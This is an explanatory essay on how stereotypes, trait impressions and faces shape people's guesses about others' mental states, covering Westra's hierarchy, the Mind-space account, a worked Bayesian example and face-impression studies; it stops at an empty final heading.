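# How Stereotypes and First Impressions Shape What We Think Others Are Thinking

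## Guessing at minds from little information

People constantly infer what others believe, want, feel or intend, often from very little information. Psychologists call this mentalising, also known as "theory of mind" or "mindreading". People can draw on years of acquaintance when the other person is an old friend, but with a stranger they rely on a quick impression of what the person is like, or on their beliefs about a group the person belongs to. Either can shape the guess before the stranger has done much.

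Suppose Ruth, an engineer, has just joined a company and says nothing in her first planning meeting. Three people notice. One thinks she is shy and guesses that she had a point to make but was afraid of making it badly. Another thinks she is arrogant and guesses that she found the discussion beneath her. The third knows only her job title, thinks "typical engineer", and guesses that she was thinking about a technical problem and didn't want to chat. All three saw the same silence, but they will act on it differently. The first may ask Ruth afterwards what she thought, while the second probably won't.

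### Sally, Anne and the marble

The usual demonstration of mentalising is the false-belief task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted it from an earlier puppet story to study autistic children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

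The right answer is the basket, although the marble is no longer there. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is. To say "the basket", a child has to set aside her own knowledge and predict from what Sally believes. The story needs a false belief because, if Sally's belief were true, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where the marble is. Most children answer correctly by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994), who helped design the task.

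The same distinction applies to Ruth. What she believed about her contribution as she sat there is a fact about her mind, separate from whether the contribution would have been any good.

### Why one silence fits so many minds

Nobody can see, hear or feel a belief. Leslie (2000) calls this the "fundamental problem" of theory of mind and asks how small children learn about things they cannot perceive. Adults have a milder version of this problem. They have to infer the cause of someone's behaviour, and the behaviour alone rarely settles it. Westra's *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy* gives the example of a stranger's smile on the subway, which could signal recognition, flirtation, politeness or a daydream. A shout through a neighbour's wall could come from a domestic row or a football match. Ruth's silence is harder to interpret than either, because almost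 anything could explain it. She may have a sore throat, or her manager may have advised her to spend the first week listening.

Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that even the false-belief task hides the difficulty of guessing what someone thinks from little information. They use the older story, in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one while he plays outside. Most people over four or five agree that he will look in the blue cupboard. But Maxi might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green one, or the two of them might have arranged the move beforehand. The story doesn't rule out either possibility, but readers do because they know how such stories work. In a planning meeting, people don't have that help, so they have to supply the missing assumptions themselves,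 and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about what someone is thinking.

Apperly and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this. If the evidence never singles out one answer, good mindreading cannot simply be accurate mindreading; it also has to produce answers that other people would recognise as plausible and appropriate. This is persuasive as an account of how people choose among candidate thoughts, but it is awkward as a standard of success because people can agree on a stereotype. If everyone at the table thinks engineers are absorbed in their own thoughts, they will all agree about Ruth, and they may all be wrong. Their partial reply is that the person whose mind is in question counts among those whose agreement matters, so Ruth could object if anyone asked her.

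### States, traits and labels

Each observer interpreted Ruth's silence using a view of what sort of person she is. That view concerned her traits, while the thoughts they were trying to guess are mental states. A mental state is a passing condition of mind, such as a belief, a wish, an emotion or an intention, while a trait is a lasting characteristic, such as shyness or honesty. Westra separates them by how people expect each to change or persist over time. Someone who thinks New York City is the capital of New York State should drop the belief on learning that it is Albany, and a wish for coffee ends once the person has drunk some. Traits are expected to last, so people wouldn't call someone honest for telling the truth only now and then. Ruth's fear of speaking, if she felt any, may have ended with the meeting, but colleagues who think she is shy expect the same again next month. Philosophers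 and psychologists dispute whether real people have traits that steady, but observers assume they do, and that assumption shapes their guesses.

Observers also readily infer lasting traits from temporary states. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, describe how people who see a stranger's momentary anger conclude that the stranger is untrustworthy. When researchers asked Chinese and British participants to describe strangers in photographs, both groups tended to use trait words like "friendly" rather than words for temporary states, like "happy".

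A first impression is a judgement of a person's traits formed on little information, such as a face, a voice or one act. "Shy" and "arrogant" are first impressions of Ruth, both drawn from one silence. A stereotype is a belief, accurate or not, about what the members of a social group are generally like. "Engineers are reserved and prefer problems to people" is a stereotype, and the third observer held it long before encountering Ruth. People hold stereotypes about professions as well as about race, gender, age and nationality, as the list of groups in iCog's blog article *How stereotypes shape our perceptions of other minds* shows. A stereotype doesn't require dislike, and the third observer may be very fond of engineers. Social psychologists reserve the word "prejudice" for the evaluative part.

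A group label can be enough to create a first impression. According to Westra, an observer who places someone in a group quickly attributes a cluster of generic traits to that person. The third observer hears "engineer" and immediately assumes that Ruth is clever, reserved and a bit literal-minded. The observer could have assumed this from the calendar invitation, before Ruth did anything. The observer then takes her silence as confirmation, but might not have noticed a friendly remark about the weather.

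Impressions from appearance and beliefs about groups also influence each other. Sutherland and Young report that people look more intelligent in glasses, and that healthier- and nicer-looking faces also seem more like nurses' faces. They suggest that impressions from faces are themselves a kind of stereotype. That is partly right, but keeping the two terms separate is useful because an observer can be right about a group and wrong about a person in it. For example, engineers might be quieter than salespeople on average, while Ruth, an engineer, is usually talkative and is quiet only because she has lost her voice.

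### How fast impressions form and how far people agree

Willis and Todorov, in *First impressions* (2006), showed people unfamiliar faces and asked them to judge attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness, with a separate experiment for each. Judgements after a tenth of a second correlated highly with those that other people made with no time limit, and extra viewing time did not significantly raise the correlation. *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* describes a follow-up with exposures as short as 17 milliseconds, in which judgements of trustworthiness rose above chance at 33 milliseconds. Above chance here means that people tended to agree with other viewers, and impressions from faces are a poor guide to who is honest. *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?* reports that children's trait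 judgements resemble those of adults by the age of five. As its title suggests, much of this research is limited by its focus on White faces.

How widely people agree depends on whether one looks at averages or single judgements. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analysed ratings of 120 faces by 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated every face twice on one of thirteen traits. The researchers split the variation in the ratings by source. The face accounted for about 10%. Differences between raters, some of whom give higher marks to everybody, accounted for 29%, and a particular rater's reaction to a particular face for another 16%. Country and region together accounted for about 3%. Most of the remaining variation, about two-fifths of the total, was inconsistency that none of these sources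 explains.

The ten per cent figure is compatible with the common claim that people agree about faces, because researchers usually work with averages. When many people rate the same face, their personal quirks and inconsistency largely cancel out. By simple arithmetic on those shares, the face would account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the mean rating of thirty people. A crowd's average rating of Ruth's face would therefore be fairly stable, and a second crowd would probably give a similar one. A single colleague's judgement is much less predictable, so it is unsurprising that one sees shyness where another sees arrogance.

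Impressions of voices follow much the same pattern. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, tested 993 people, some of whom heard only German speakers saying "Guten Morgen". Listeners agreed most about gender and age. On inferred traits such as trustworthiness and friendliness, personal taste mattered as much as shared judgement. The researchers counted only a listener's consistent reactions to particular voices as personal taste. They left out a general tendency to give high ratings, since that may reflect only how someone uses the scale. In all these studies, people with nothing at stake judged photographs and short clips, so the exact shares may not carry over to an office, though the mixture of shared and personal judgement probably does.

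### Shortcut, bias and three separate complaints

In *Robust, Efficient, Dynamic Theory of Mind*, a doctoral thesis on how people save effort when working out what others are thinking, Roth (2024) defines heuristics as shortcuts that can reach sufficiently accurate solutions with far fewer resources. They are often, but not always, good enough. Reading Ruth's thoughts off a trait or a job title fits this description because it spares the observer the work of getting to know her. Calling it a heuristic is not a criticism, since people with limited time and attention could hardly do without some shortcut of this kind.

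Any shortcut is sometimes wrong, so one bad guess doesn't make it a bias. It is a bias when its errors repeatedly lean in the same direction. If the third observer assumes every quiet engineer is absorbed in a problem, he or she will misread the bored, hurt and intimidated ones in the same way, and meeting more of them will not make the errors cancel out.

Psychologists often use "bias" more loosely, for any consistent effect of a label on a judgement, which groups together complaints that need different evidence. Westra describes an experiment by Sagar and Schofield (1980), who showed sixth-graders ambiguous school scenes, such as one pupil bumping into another in the hallway or taking a pencil without asking. The researchers changed only the race of the pupil who acted. The children judged the same behaviour meaner and more threatening when that pupil was Black.

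This is good evidence that race influenced the children's judgments, since nothing else differed. It doesn't show whether those judgments were accurate, because the scenes were invented and left the pupil's intention open, so there was no correct answer. To show inaccuracy, a researcher needs some independent record of what the person was thinking. But a Black pupil who gets less benefit of the doubt than a White pupil for the same bump is treated unfairly, even if no one has measured how often such judgments are wrong.

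A correct guess about someone's thoughts can also lead to unfair treatment. Suppose the third observer is right that Ruth was thinking about a technical problem. If he therefore stops asking engineers for their views in meetings, she loses a chance to speak because of what he believes about other people. Sutherland and Young similarly argue that it helps an observer to know that men more often appear powerful and women more often appease, however unfair the social reasons for that pattern.

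Ruth's colleagues will keep guessing what she is thinking anyway. How does knowing one of her traits or her job title change their guesses? What wrong guesses and worse treatment does it lead to? If one of them noticed he was using this shortcut, could he undo its effect?

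## From a trait or a group label to a predicted thought

A colleague who has decided that Ruth is shy can't tell from that alone what she was thinking in the planning meeting. She might have been worrying about how she sounded, silently agreeing with everyone, or wondering what to cook that evening. To predict a thought from the trait, the colleague also needs some idea of what shy people tend to believe and want when others are talking. The philosopher Evan Westra has proposed an account of how people make that step, and three psychologists have proposed one that is similar in many ways, the Mind-space account.

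### Westra's hierarchy

Westra starts with ordinary actions, which people organise in layers. A thirsty person forms the goal of getting a drink. That goal leads to smaller ones, such as walking to the kitchen and opening the fridge, and each of those leads to movements, such as gripping the handle and pulling. The goal of getting a drink lasts until the person has drunk, much longer than the grip on the handle.

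An observer can work down the same layers to predict what the person will do. Anyone who guesses that the person walking towards the kitchen wants a drink will expect her to reach for the fridge or the tap, and won't consider that she may be going to empty the dishwasher. The guess about her goal sets the priors for the guesses beneath it, that is, how probable the observer takes each one to be before considering the evidence at hand. A high prior may only mean that an explanation comes to mind readily, since Westra doesn't suppose that observers list every possible goal and give each a number.

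Traits belong at the top of this hierarchy because people expect them to last longest. Westra adds in *Character and theory of mind* that traits affect action only indirectly. An honest person who finds a wallet thinks about the wallet and its owner, and doesn't reason from the premise "I am honest". Her honesty makes her likely to want the owner to have the wallet back. An observer who thinks she is honest will therefore predict that wish first, then a plan to satisfy it, and then the movements that carry out the plan.

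In Westra's wallet example, if you think your friend Claire is honest, you expect her to pick up the wallet, pocket it and take it to the police station, but if you think she is dishonest, you expect her to pick it up, put it in her bag and walk away with the cash. Her first movements are almost identical in both cases, so someone watching her pick up the wallet can guess her plan only from a view of her character. In another of Westra's examples, your friend George sees his wife talking to an attractive man. If you think George is insecure, you expect him to suspect her and make a scene, and if you think he is confident, you expect him to assume that the chat is innocent and say hello.

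A group label shapes predictions about a person's thoughts by first suggesting traits. Westra draws on work by the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues, who found that the traits in most stereotypes fall along two dimensions, warmth (friendly, honest, kind) and competence (intelligent, skilled, confident). People tend to see the elderly as warm but not very competent, for instance, and lawyers as competent but cold. Westra argues that a label suggesting low warmth raises the prior for harmful or deceitful intentions. He proposes more tentatively that a label suggesting low competence raises the prior for ignorance and false beliefs. That would explain why mock jurors judge elderly witnesses' memories to be less accurate than those of younger adults, and why measures of ageist stereotypes predict those judgements.

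A stereotype contains very little about any particular situation. Suppose an observer in a business negotiation shares the common stereotype that a certain group is greedy, and a member of that group frowns across the table. The observer first infers a general wish for wealth, then a specific wish not to give up shares in the company, and finally reads the frown as reluctance, when it might have been concentration. Ruth's third colleague reasons in the same way from "engineer" to "reserved and fond of problems", then to "would sooner be working on something", and finally to the technical problem that supposedly kept her quiet.

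Westra uses this account to explain the experiment in which sixth-graders judged a bump in the hallway more threatening when the pupil was Black. Fiske and her colleagues found that Americans rated Black people as less warm than White people, and Westra suggests that the children inferred low warmth from skin colour, and an intention to harm from low warmth. The explanation fits, but it combines separate studies with different participants, and neither study shows anyone making both inferences.

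Better evidence supports the step from the label to the trait. After reading "Alice solved the mystery halfway through the book", people are slow to confirm that the word "clever" was not in the sentence, which suggests that they inferred cleverness without being asked to. Wigboldus and colleagues found that this delay shrank when the sentence described a garbage man solving the mystery. The evidence of cleverness was the same, but the job title seems to have made readers less likely to infer it.

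### When the prediction fails

If an observer predicts that Claire will keep the wallet and she hands it to a police officer, then on Westra's account the error passes back up the hierarchy and prompts a revision. The observer could revise only the lower layers, by deciding that Claire noticed someone watching, or could go higher and stop thinking of her as dishonest. If a stereotype produced the prediction, the observer could also revise the stereotype.

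Westra asks why mistaken stereotypes persist if wrong predictions lead people to revise their beliefs. His answer is that a good predictor has to ignore some errors. Even an accurate belief about people will sometimes fail in a particular case, and someone who revised it after every failure would often be reacting to chance. So people discount some errors as noise, and they discount more of them when they expect their existing beliefs to be reliable. An observer who is confident of a stereotype will therefore treat people who don't fit it as exceptions.

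Westra takes some encouragement from studies by McGlothlin and Killen, who showed children ambiguous pictures, such as one child picking up money from the ground behind another. Children were more likely to see wrongdoing, such as theft, when the child in the picture was Black. But children at racially mixed schools did not attribute harmful intentions to the Black child more often. This is consistent with regular contact correcting the stereotype, but families don't choose schools at random, so the children at mixed schools may have differed in other ways.

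Correcting a guess about one person doesn't necessarily change the guess about the next person. In two experiments with 142 and 90 people, reported in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025), participants inferred the views of members of their own group and another group, then learned how accurate they had been. Feedback about particular individuals made participants more accurate about those individuals, whichever group they belonged to, but not about other members of the group. In Westra's terms, participants seem to have revised their picture of the person but not of the group. A short experiment is very different from years in the same classroom.

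Whether people really have steady traits is disputed, but this account only requires observers to believe in them. Isen and Levin, for instance, found that people who had just come across a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers, which suggests that generosity is rather changeable. Westra accepts that the belief in traits must have some predictive value, or it would be strange for people to rely on it so much. People may really have fairly stable traits, or beliefs about traits may give observers a useful starting point that they can correct. Observers may also be picking up on something else, such as a person's status, and mistaking it for character.

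### Mind-space

In *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) begin by criticising the usual tests of mentalising. In the Sally and Anne story, the correct answer is that Sally will look in her basket. But if Sally were extremely suspicious and thought that Anne steals things, she might well look in Anne's box first, and a participant who knew this would be right to say so. The usual test doesn't allow for this answer because it tells participants nothing about Sally's character.

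Conway and colleagues propose that people represent minds as locations in a space with many dimensions, an idea borrowed from research on face recognition. In "face-space", each face has a position on dimensions such as jaw width. In Mind-space, the dimensions can be any respect in which minds differ, such as suspiciousness, memory, intelligence or political outlook. A person's location is their position on all the dimensions at once, and observers use it, together with the situation, to judge how likely the person is to have a particular thought.

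Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, illustrate this with a person lying in bed in the dark when the room suddenly turns cold. If you think she is superstitious, you may expect her to believe there is a ghost in the room, but if you think she is a sceptic, you are more likely to expect her to believe a window has blown open.

How much a person's traits help an observer predict her thoughts depends on how much the situation already reveals. If a bear is chasing someone, an observer can guess what she is thinking while knowing almost nothing about her character. In other situations, the person's character is the better guide. Conway and colleagues give the example of Owen, who has to guess where two people will look for their chocolate. The situation suggests that both will look in the cupboard where they left it. Owen keeps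 that prediction for Anne, but he knows that Walter is very forgetful, so he lowers the probability that Walter will remember the cupboard. Owen must also be reasonably sure about Walter, because an observer with only a vague idea of where someone falls on a trait dimension can't make a precise prediction from it.

The dimensions may be correlated. If suspicious people tend to be aggressive, an observer who learns that Sally is suspicious will also move her towards the aggressive end of another dimension. This is one way to explain how a first impression spreads to traits the observer has no direct evidence about. The inference can go wrong if the observer misjudges how suspicious Sally is or how closely the two traits go together.

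People presumably build this space from the minds they have met. Someone who has lived among untrustworthy people may assume that the average person is fairly suspicious. If this observer knew nothing about Sally, they would assume she was about that suspicious and expect her to believe that Anne may have moved the ball. Conway and colleagues connect this with Happé and Frith's suggestion that some children from abusive or neglectful homes develop a model of "nasty minds" and expect aggression and deceit from everyone. Such a child could reason well from their experience at home and still misjudge a friendly teacher.

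The account also differs here from simulation theory, which holds that people work out what others think by imagining themselves in the other person's place. On that view, observers should project, or assume that others think as they would. Conway and colleagues argue that observers who know nothing about a stranger start from their idea of the average mind rather than from their own. People who are close to average in the relevant respects can use their own reactions as a good guide to such a stranger, but a very anxious person who knows that she is unusually anxious would do better to set hers aside.

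There is some evidence that people keep track of lasting features of minds. Conway and colleagues point out that adults often speak to older people in slower, shorter sentences, which suggests that they are adjusting to assumptions about an older person's memory and speed of thought. Conway and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study by Ma and colleagues. A brain region typically responds less when the same kind of information is repeated. In that study, part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded less when an honest act followed either an honest or a dishonest one, as one would expect if the region represents honesty as a single dimension with two ends.

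### Where the two accounts part

Westra and the Mind-space researchers agree that observers form a view of a person's lasting characteristics, and that this view changes how likely they think the person is to have particular thoughts. Both use the mathematics of probability to describe the change, and Westra says his account would fit other models of the same general kind. Both also say that observers use more than traits. Westra's other sources include gaze, emotional expressions and the observer's own beliefs, and Conway and colleagues give the situation a large role.

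Westra wants to explain how a stereotype gets into people's judgements of one another's intentions, so he needs the intermediate layers, from a trait to a general wish to a specific plan. Conway and colleagues, by contrast, want to explain why some people are better than others at working out what someone thinks. Their account can identify where an observer goes wrong. The observer may have a poor idea of how minds vary, misjudge what type of mind this person has, not know what that type of mind would think in this situation, or not bother to consider the person's type at all.

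They also treat stereotypes differently. For Westra, a stereotype is a stored cluster of traits, which people who hold it often see as a fixed inner essence of the group. Conway and colleagues suggest that people may stereotype because their Mind-space is badly calibrated for groups they seldom meet, so members of those groups seem alike to them. This seems to explain why people fail to tell group members apart, but someone who can't tell them apart can still be right about the group's average. The third colleague might know exactly how reserved engineers are on average but not know how much they vary.

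The difference has a testable consequence. If contact with another group simply replaces false beliefs about it with true ones, it should not make the observer worse at understanding anyone else. Conway and colleagues expect it to make observers slightly worse at understanding their own group, because one space has to represent minds from both populations. Similarly, people who learn to recognise faces from another ethnic group become slightly worse at recognising faces from their own.

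### An example in numbers

Bayes' rule makes it possible to see how much an impression should matter. Suppose that, on the morning after the meeting, Ruth is standing alone in the office kitchen, and two colleagues, Hanna and Piet, each wonder whether she is unwilling to talk. They agree that a shy person in that position would be unwilling to talk with a probability of 0.6, and a person who isn't shy with a probability of 0.2. They disagree about Ruth. Hanna is 70% sure that she is shy, and Piet is only 30% sure. (All of these figures are invented.)

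Each of them has to average over the possibilities that Ruth is shy and that she is not. For Hanna, the probability that Ruth is unwilling to talk is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. For Piet, it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Their 40-point disagreement about Ruth's character becomes a 16-point disagreement about her present state of mind because shyness is only a moderately good guide to unwillingness. If all shy people were unwilling to talk and nobody else was, the disagreement would stay at 40 points. When there are several steps between a label and a predicted thought, as in Westra's account, the label's influence can weaken at each step.

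Ruth might now look up and give a small nod. Hanna and Piet think someone unwilling to talk is two-thirds as likely to do this as someone willing, so the nod is weak evidence against unwillingness. Or she might smile, move her bag off the next chair and ask about their weekend, which they think is only a tenth as likely from someone unwilling to talk. These fractions are likelihood ratios, and applying Bayes' rule means multiplying the odds by them. Hanna's probability of 0.48 that Ruth is unwilling corresponds to odds of 0.48 to 0.52, or about 0.92. After the nod, the odds are 0.92 × 2/3, or about 0.62, which is a probability of 0.38.

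| Probability that Ruth is unwilling to talk | Hanna | Piet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she does anything | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| After the nod (likelihood ratio 2/3) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| After the invitation to sit (likelihood ratio 1/10) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

After the nod, the two colleagues still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. Once Ruth has made room for them and started a conversation, both think it very unlikely that she wants to be left alone, and their earlier views of her character hardly matter. An impression therefore makes the most difference when there is little other evidence, as is usually the case with a silent stranger.

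The same rule also works upwards, from Ruth's behaviour to her character, which is the feedback in Westra's account. Even after the friendly invitation, Hanna should still be about 57% sure that Ruth is shy, down from 70%. Her guess about Ruth's present state of mind has changed sharply, but her view of Ruth's character has moved only a little. This is reasonable because, by her own estimate, shy people are willing to talk 40% of the time, so one friendly conversation is not very surprising from a shy person. If she finds Ruth alone in the kitchen again the next day, she should start from a probability of 0.43 that Ruth is unwilling to talk, compared with 0.48 the first time.

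The calculation assumes that Hanna and Piet see the same thing when Ruth nods, but they might not. Hanna could take the nod as the least that politeness requires of a shy woman who wants to be alone, while Piet takes it as an invitation. The same thing happens with the frown in Westra's negotiation, where the observer's opinion of the person affects what the evidence seems to be. Hanna and Piet could then both follow Bayes' rule and still end up further apart than the table suggests.

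### Do people actually reason this way?

Conway and colleagues tested the Mind-space account in four experiments published in 2020. In the first, participants who understood more accurately which personality traits tend to go together in the population were better at inferring mental states. In the second, participants with a more accurate understanding of traits were also better at judging other people's personality and intelligence.

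These two results are correlations, and someone who is clever, or who pays close attention to people, could do well on every measure without using one skill to help with another. The measure of mental-state inference was also limited because, as with the invented school scenes, there were no real thoughts to check the answers against. Long and colleagues explain that participants watched a film of a social interaction and answered questions about the characters, and that the correct answers came from the script and from what a sample of other viewers thought. A high score therefore shows that a participant understood the characters as most people do. For this reason, Long and colleagues designed a test using real people who had reported what they were thinking.

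The third and fourth experiments bear more directly on how people get from a trait to a thought. In the third, the researchers found that where participants placed a person on the trait dimensions affected how likely they thought the person was to have particular mental states. In the fourth, they found the same effect even for mental states that participants could predict only by knowing how traits go together. If you hear that Sally is suspicious, for example, you may expect her to have angry thoughts because you believe suspicious people tend to be aggressive.

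Lin and Thornton (2023), in *Evidence for bidirectional causation between trait and mental state inferences*, reached a similar conclusion in four preregistered studies with 762 participants in total. They first asked participants about strangers in Hollywood films and home videos, and then about their own friends and relatives. In both studies, when participants thought two people had similar traits, they also thought the two experienced various mental states about equally often. But this correlation could come from something else participants knew, such as a person's occupation. So in another study, the researchers gave participants short biographies, with a photograph and a description, that made some people seem similar in character. Participants then expected those people to have similar mental states across a range of situations.

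People who change their view of a group's traits don't necessarily use those traits more to infer what its members think. In *Anti‐social learning*, a study of how language affects mentalising, participants read articles about groups they did not belong to. When the articles mentioned what members thought and felt, participants judged the members to be more trusting and more carefree, but they did not become more inclined to use such traits when inferring what a member was thinking. The articles varied widely in content and in how many mental states they mentioned, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, the result fits the Mind-space researchers' view that placing a person on a dimension and using that placement are separate abilities.

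### Predicting behaviour without thinking about minds

Some philosophers doubt that stereotypes have much to do with mentalising. Kristin Andrews, and separately Anika Fiebich and Max Coltheart, defend pluralism about folk psychology, the everyday understanding of other people. They argue that people predict behaviour in many ways, several of which involve no thought about minds. In Fiebich and Coltheart's example, an observer who associates police officers and donut shops with eating donuts will expect an officer in a donut shop to eat one, without having any view about what the officer believes or wants.

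Traits can work in the same way. An observer who associates uncles with generosity, and generosity with large tips, may expect somebody's uncle to leave a large tip. This version is a serious rival to Westra's account because it includes the trait and leaves out only the thoughts that he puts between the trait and the behaviour.

Westra replies that association alone can't explain why stereotypes change the mental states people attribute. If a stereotype took observers straight from the group to the behaviour, it should not affect whether they thought a bump was deliberate. He concedes that associations may account for some predictions, which is sensible because the evidence for his reply is ambiguous. The sixth-graders rated how mean and threatening an act was, and the younger children in McGlothlin and Killen's studies judged whether it was wrong. Children who simply associated a group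 with bad behaviour might have given the same answers. Westra acknowledges this possibility for McGlothlin and Killen's results but thinks it implausible, since children of that age can consider intentions when they judge blame.

The experiments by Conway's group and by Lin and Thornton answer this worry better, because participants judged mental states directly. They show that people can infer a thought from a trait when a researcher asks them to. A pluralist can accept this and still say that people seldom do it when they only want to know what will happen next.

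Suppose the generous uncle in the restaurant example believes the bill already includes service. Most people would now expect a small tip or none, although he is as generous as before and still in a restaurant. The association between generosity and large tips gives the wrong prediction, and an observer can correct it only by considering what the uncle believes. So the pluralists are probably right about routine situations, in which nobody has unusual beliefs and habitual expectations are enough. Westra's account is needed when the prediction depends on how a particular person sees the situation, as it does with Ruth's silence, where her colleagues already know what she did and want to know why.

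### Intentions before personality

In *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?*, Malle and Holbrook (2012) showed people a wide range of behaviours, in writing or on video, and studied four inferences that people may draw from a behaviour: whether it was intentional, and what the person wanted, believed, and was like. Over five studies, people inferred intentions and desires most often and most quickly, then beliefs, then personality. If people infer someone's personality after inferring what she wants, it is hard to see how they could be using the personality to infer the want.

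Part of the answer is that Malle and Holbrook measured what people conclude from a behaviour they have just observed, not the priors they bring to it. Ruth's third colleague thought her reserved as soon as he heard her job title, so he didn't need to infer this from her silence. Appearance can have the same effect before a person has done anything. Willis and Todorov found that people can form a judgement of character after seeing a face for a tenth of a second. How quickly people infer a trait from an act therefore doesn't show whether a trait they already had in mind affected how they interpreted it.

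The order Malle and Holbrook found also fits the upward half of Westra's account, in which observers revise their view of a person's character based on what she seems to want. He cites a study by Krull and colleagues in which participants were less likely to infer a helpful character from a helpful act if the person seemed unwilling. In the remaining study by Lin and Thornton, participants learned which mental states various people experienced in a range of situations. When two people had similar states, participants attributed similar traits to them. So people infer traits from mental states as well as mental states from traits. Someone who sees a stranger frown may think she is stressed, come to see her as an anxious person if she often seems stressed, and then expect her to be anxious the next time.

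Lin and Thornton's experiments show that people with similar traits seem likely to have similar mental states, and that people with similar states seem likely to have similar traits. Lin and Thornton also argue that if traits and states each cause inferences about the other, the relation between them must be strictly monotonic, so that whenever one goes up the other does too. This doesn't follow, because the tendencies they found are much looser than a rule that assigns exactly one trait to each state. For example, unwillingness to talk may come from shyness, arrogance or a sore throat, so an observer who sees that Ruth is unwilling to talk can find shyness more likely without being able to conclude that she is shy.

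Malle and Holbrook's result does count against the stronger claim that people must judge someone's character before they can make any sense of what she is doing. Westra doesn't make that claim, and it would be false of most encounters on a busy street, where people see at once that a man wants to cross the road without judging his character. A direct test of Westra's weaker claim would give people a trait or a group label before they watch an ambiguous act, then time their judgements of the intention behind it. If Westra is right, people should think of an intention that fits the label sooner than one that doesn't.

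## How a face changes the feelings people attribute

Ruth's colleagues could use her job title and her silence, but a stranger on a train offers little more than a face, and people form trait impressions from a face in a tenth of a second. Lin and Thornton gave their participants a written description along with each photograph, so the description may have influenced the answers more than the face did. *How trait impressions of faces shape subsequent mental state inferences* (Lin, Keles and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a face alone can change the feelings that people attribute to someone. The study had 9,585 participants, 5,260 in the United States and the rest in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. It was a registered report, which means that the journal accepted the hypotheses and the analysis plan before the researchers collected their data, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis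 gave a striking result.

### Sixty states, thirteen traits and a hundred faces

Researchers who pick a few traits and emotions by hand may pick ones that obviously go together. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues started with long lists and shortened them using set rules. They collected 404 words for mental states from earlier research, removed those for illnesses, bodily conditions and vague processes such as "thinking", and dropped unclear words and near-synonyms. This left 60 states, including "bored", "homesick", "smug" and "threatened".

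They cut 482 trait words to 13 by a similar process, mostly keeping words on which people agreed fairly well when judging faces. The 13 were easygoing, sensitive, serious, abusive, leader-like, articulate, disorderly, feminine, strong, beautiful, youthful, unhealthy and white. These traits include race, gender and age, so some of the results concern beliefs about groups as much as impressions of character.

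The researchers chose 50 women and 50 men from 764 photographs of neutral faces in three databases, selecting faces whose features differed as much as possible. Of the 100, 58 were White, 26 Black and 16 Asian.

Each state had one short scenario. For "attentive" it was listening to safety instructions, and for "embarrassed" it was noticing that one's shirt is on inside out. The researchers preferred scenarios that would make an average person feel the state to some degree but that people disagreed about, because if a scenario affected everyone equally, a face could not change the feelings people attribute.

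Each participant judged only one state. They saw a face, imagined that person in the scenario, and rated how strongly the person would feel the state, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The instructions explained that the people in the photographs had kept a neutral expression on request and might look different in the scenario. Other participants, who saw no scenarios, rated the same faces on the 13 traits. Another group rated how much each face seemed to show eight passing states, such as anger or gloom.

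### What the trait ratings predicted

Lin and colleagues then used the trait ratings to predict the scenario ratings. They fitted a statistical model to 80 of the faces, used it to predict the ratings of the other 20, and repeated this 2,000 times with different splits. Across the 60 states, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.97.

That is very high for psychology, partly because of the design. The model predicted the average rating from up to fifty people, which is far more stable than any one person's. The scenario was also the same for every face, so only the person in the photograph could make the ratings differ. The correlation therefore describes how people rank different strangers in one situation, but not how much a face matters compared with the situation. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*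 describes a study that made this comparison using facial expressions. Judgements based on the situation alone were much closer to judgements based on both cues than those based on the face alone were. So the situation probably sets the general level of embarrassment people expect, and the face moves it up or down a little.

Another difficulty is that a neutral face can resemble an expression. A man with low, heavy brows may look cross when he is calm, and participants may have responded to his apparent mood instead of his apparent character. To separate the two, the researchers collected ratings of the eight passing states. After accounting for these, the trait ratings still explained a further 39% of the variation between faces, on average, for 47 of the 60 states. But across all 60 states, another 46% on average could be explained equally well by the trait ratings or the mood ratings,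 so it is unclear whether that share reflects apparent character or apparent mood.

The traits' contribution also varied by feeling. They explained 84% of the variation in judgments of how threatened people would feel, but only 1% for how satisfied. Lin and colleagues suggest that character makes little difference in some scenarios. The scenario for "satisfied" was getting home from a long vacation, which would please almost anybody.

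The figure for "threatened" should be interpreted more cautiously because the scenario was reading news about stigma against one's own group, and participants had to infer that group from the face. A participant could expect a Black reader to find such news more threatening than a White reader because of a belief about how society treats the two groups, without holding any view of either reader's character.

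Lin and colleagues also looked for patterns in which states people attributed most strongly to which faces. Four patterns explained most of the variation, and the researchers named them sentimental, youthful, empathetic and competent. Earlier research without faces had found three dimensions, roughly how pleasant a state is, how rational it is and how much it affects other people. Only the youthful pattern clearly matched one of these, because people attributed pleasant states to young-looking faces. The researchers conclude that seeing a face changes how people organise mental states. They may be right, but some of the difference could be due to the method, because the earlier dimensions came from ratings of the words for the states on 16 scales.

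### Editing the face

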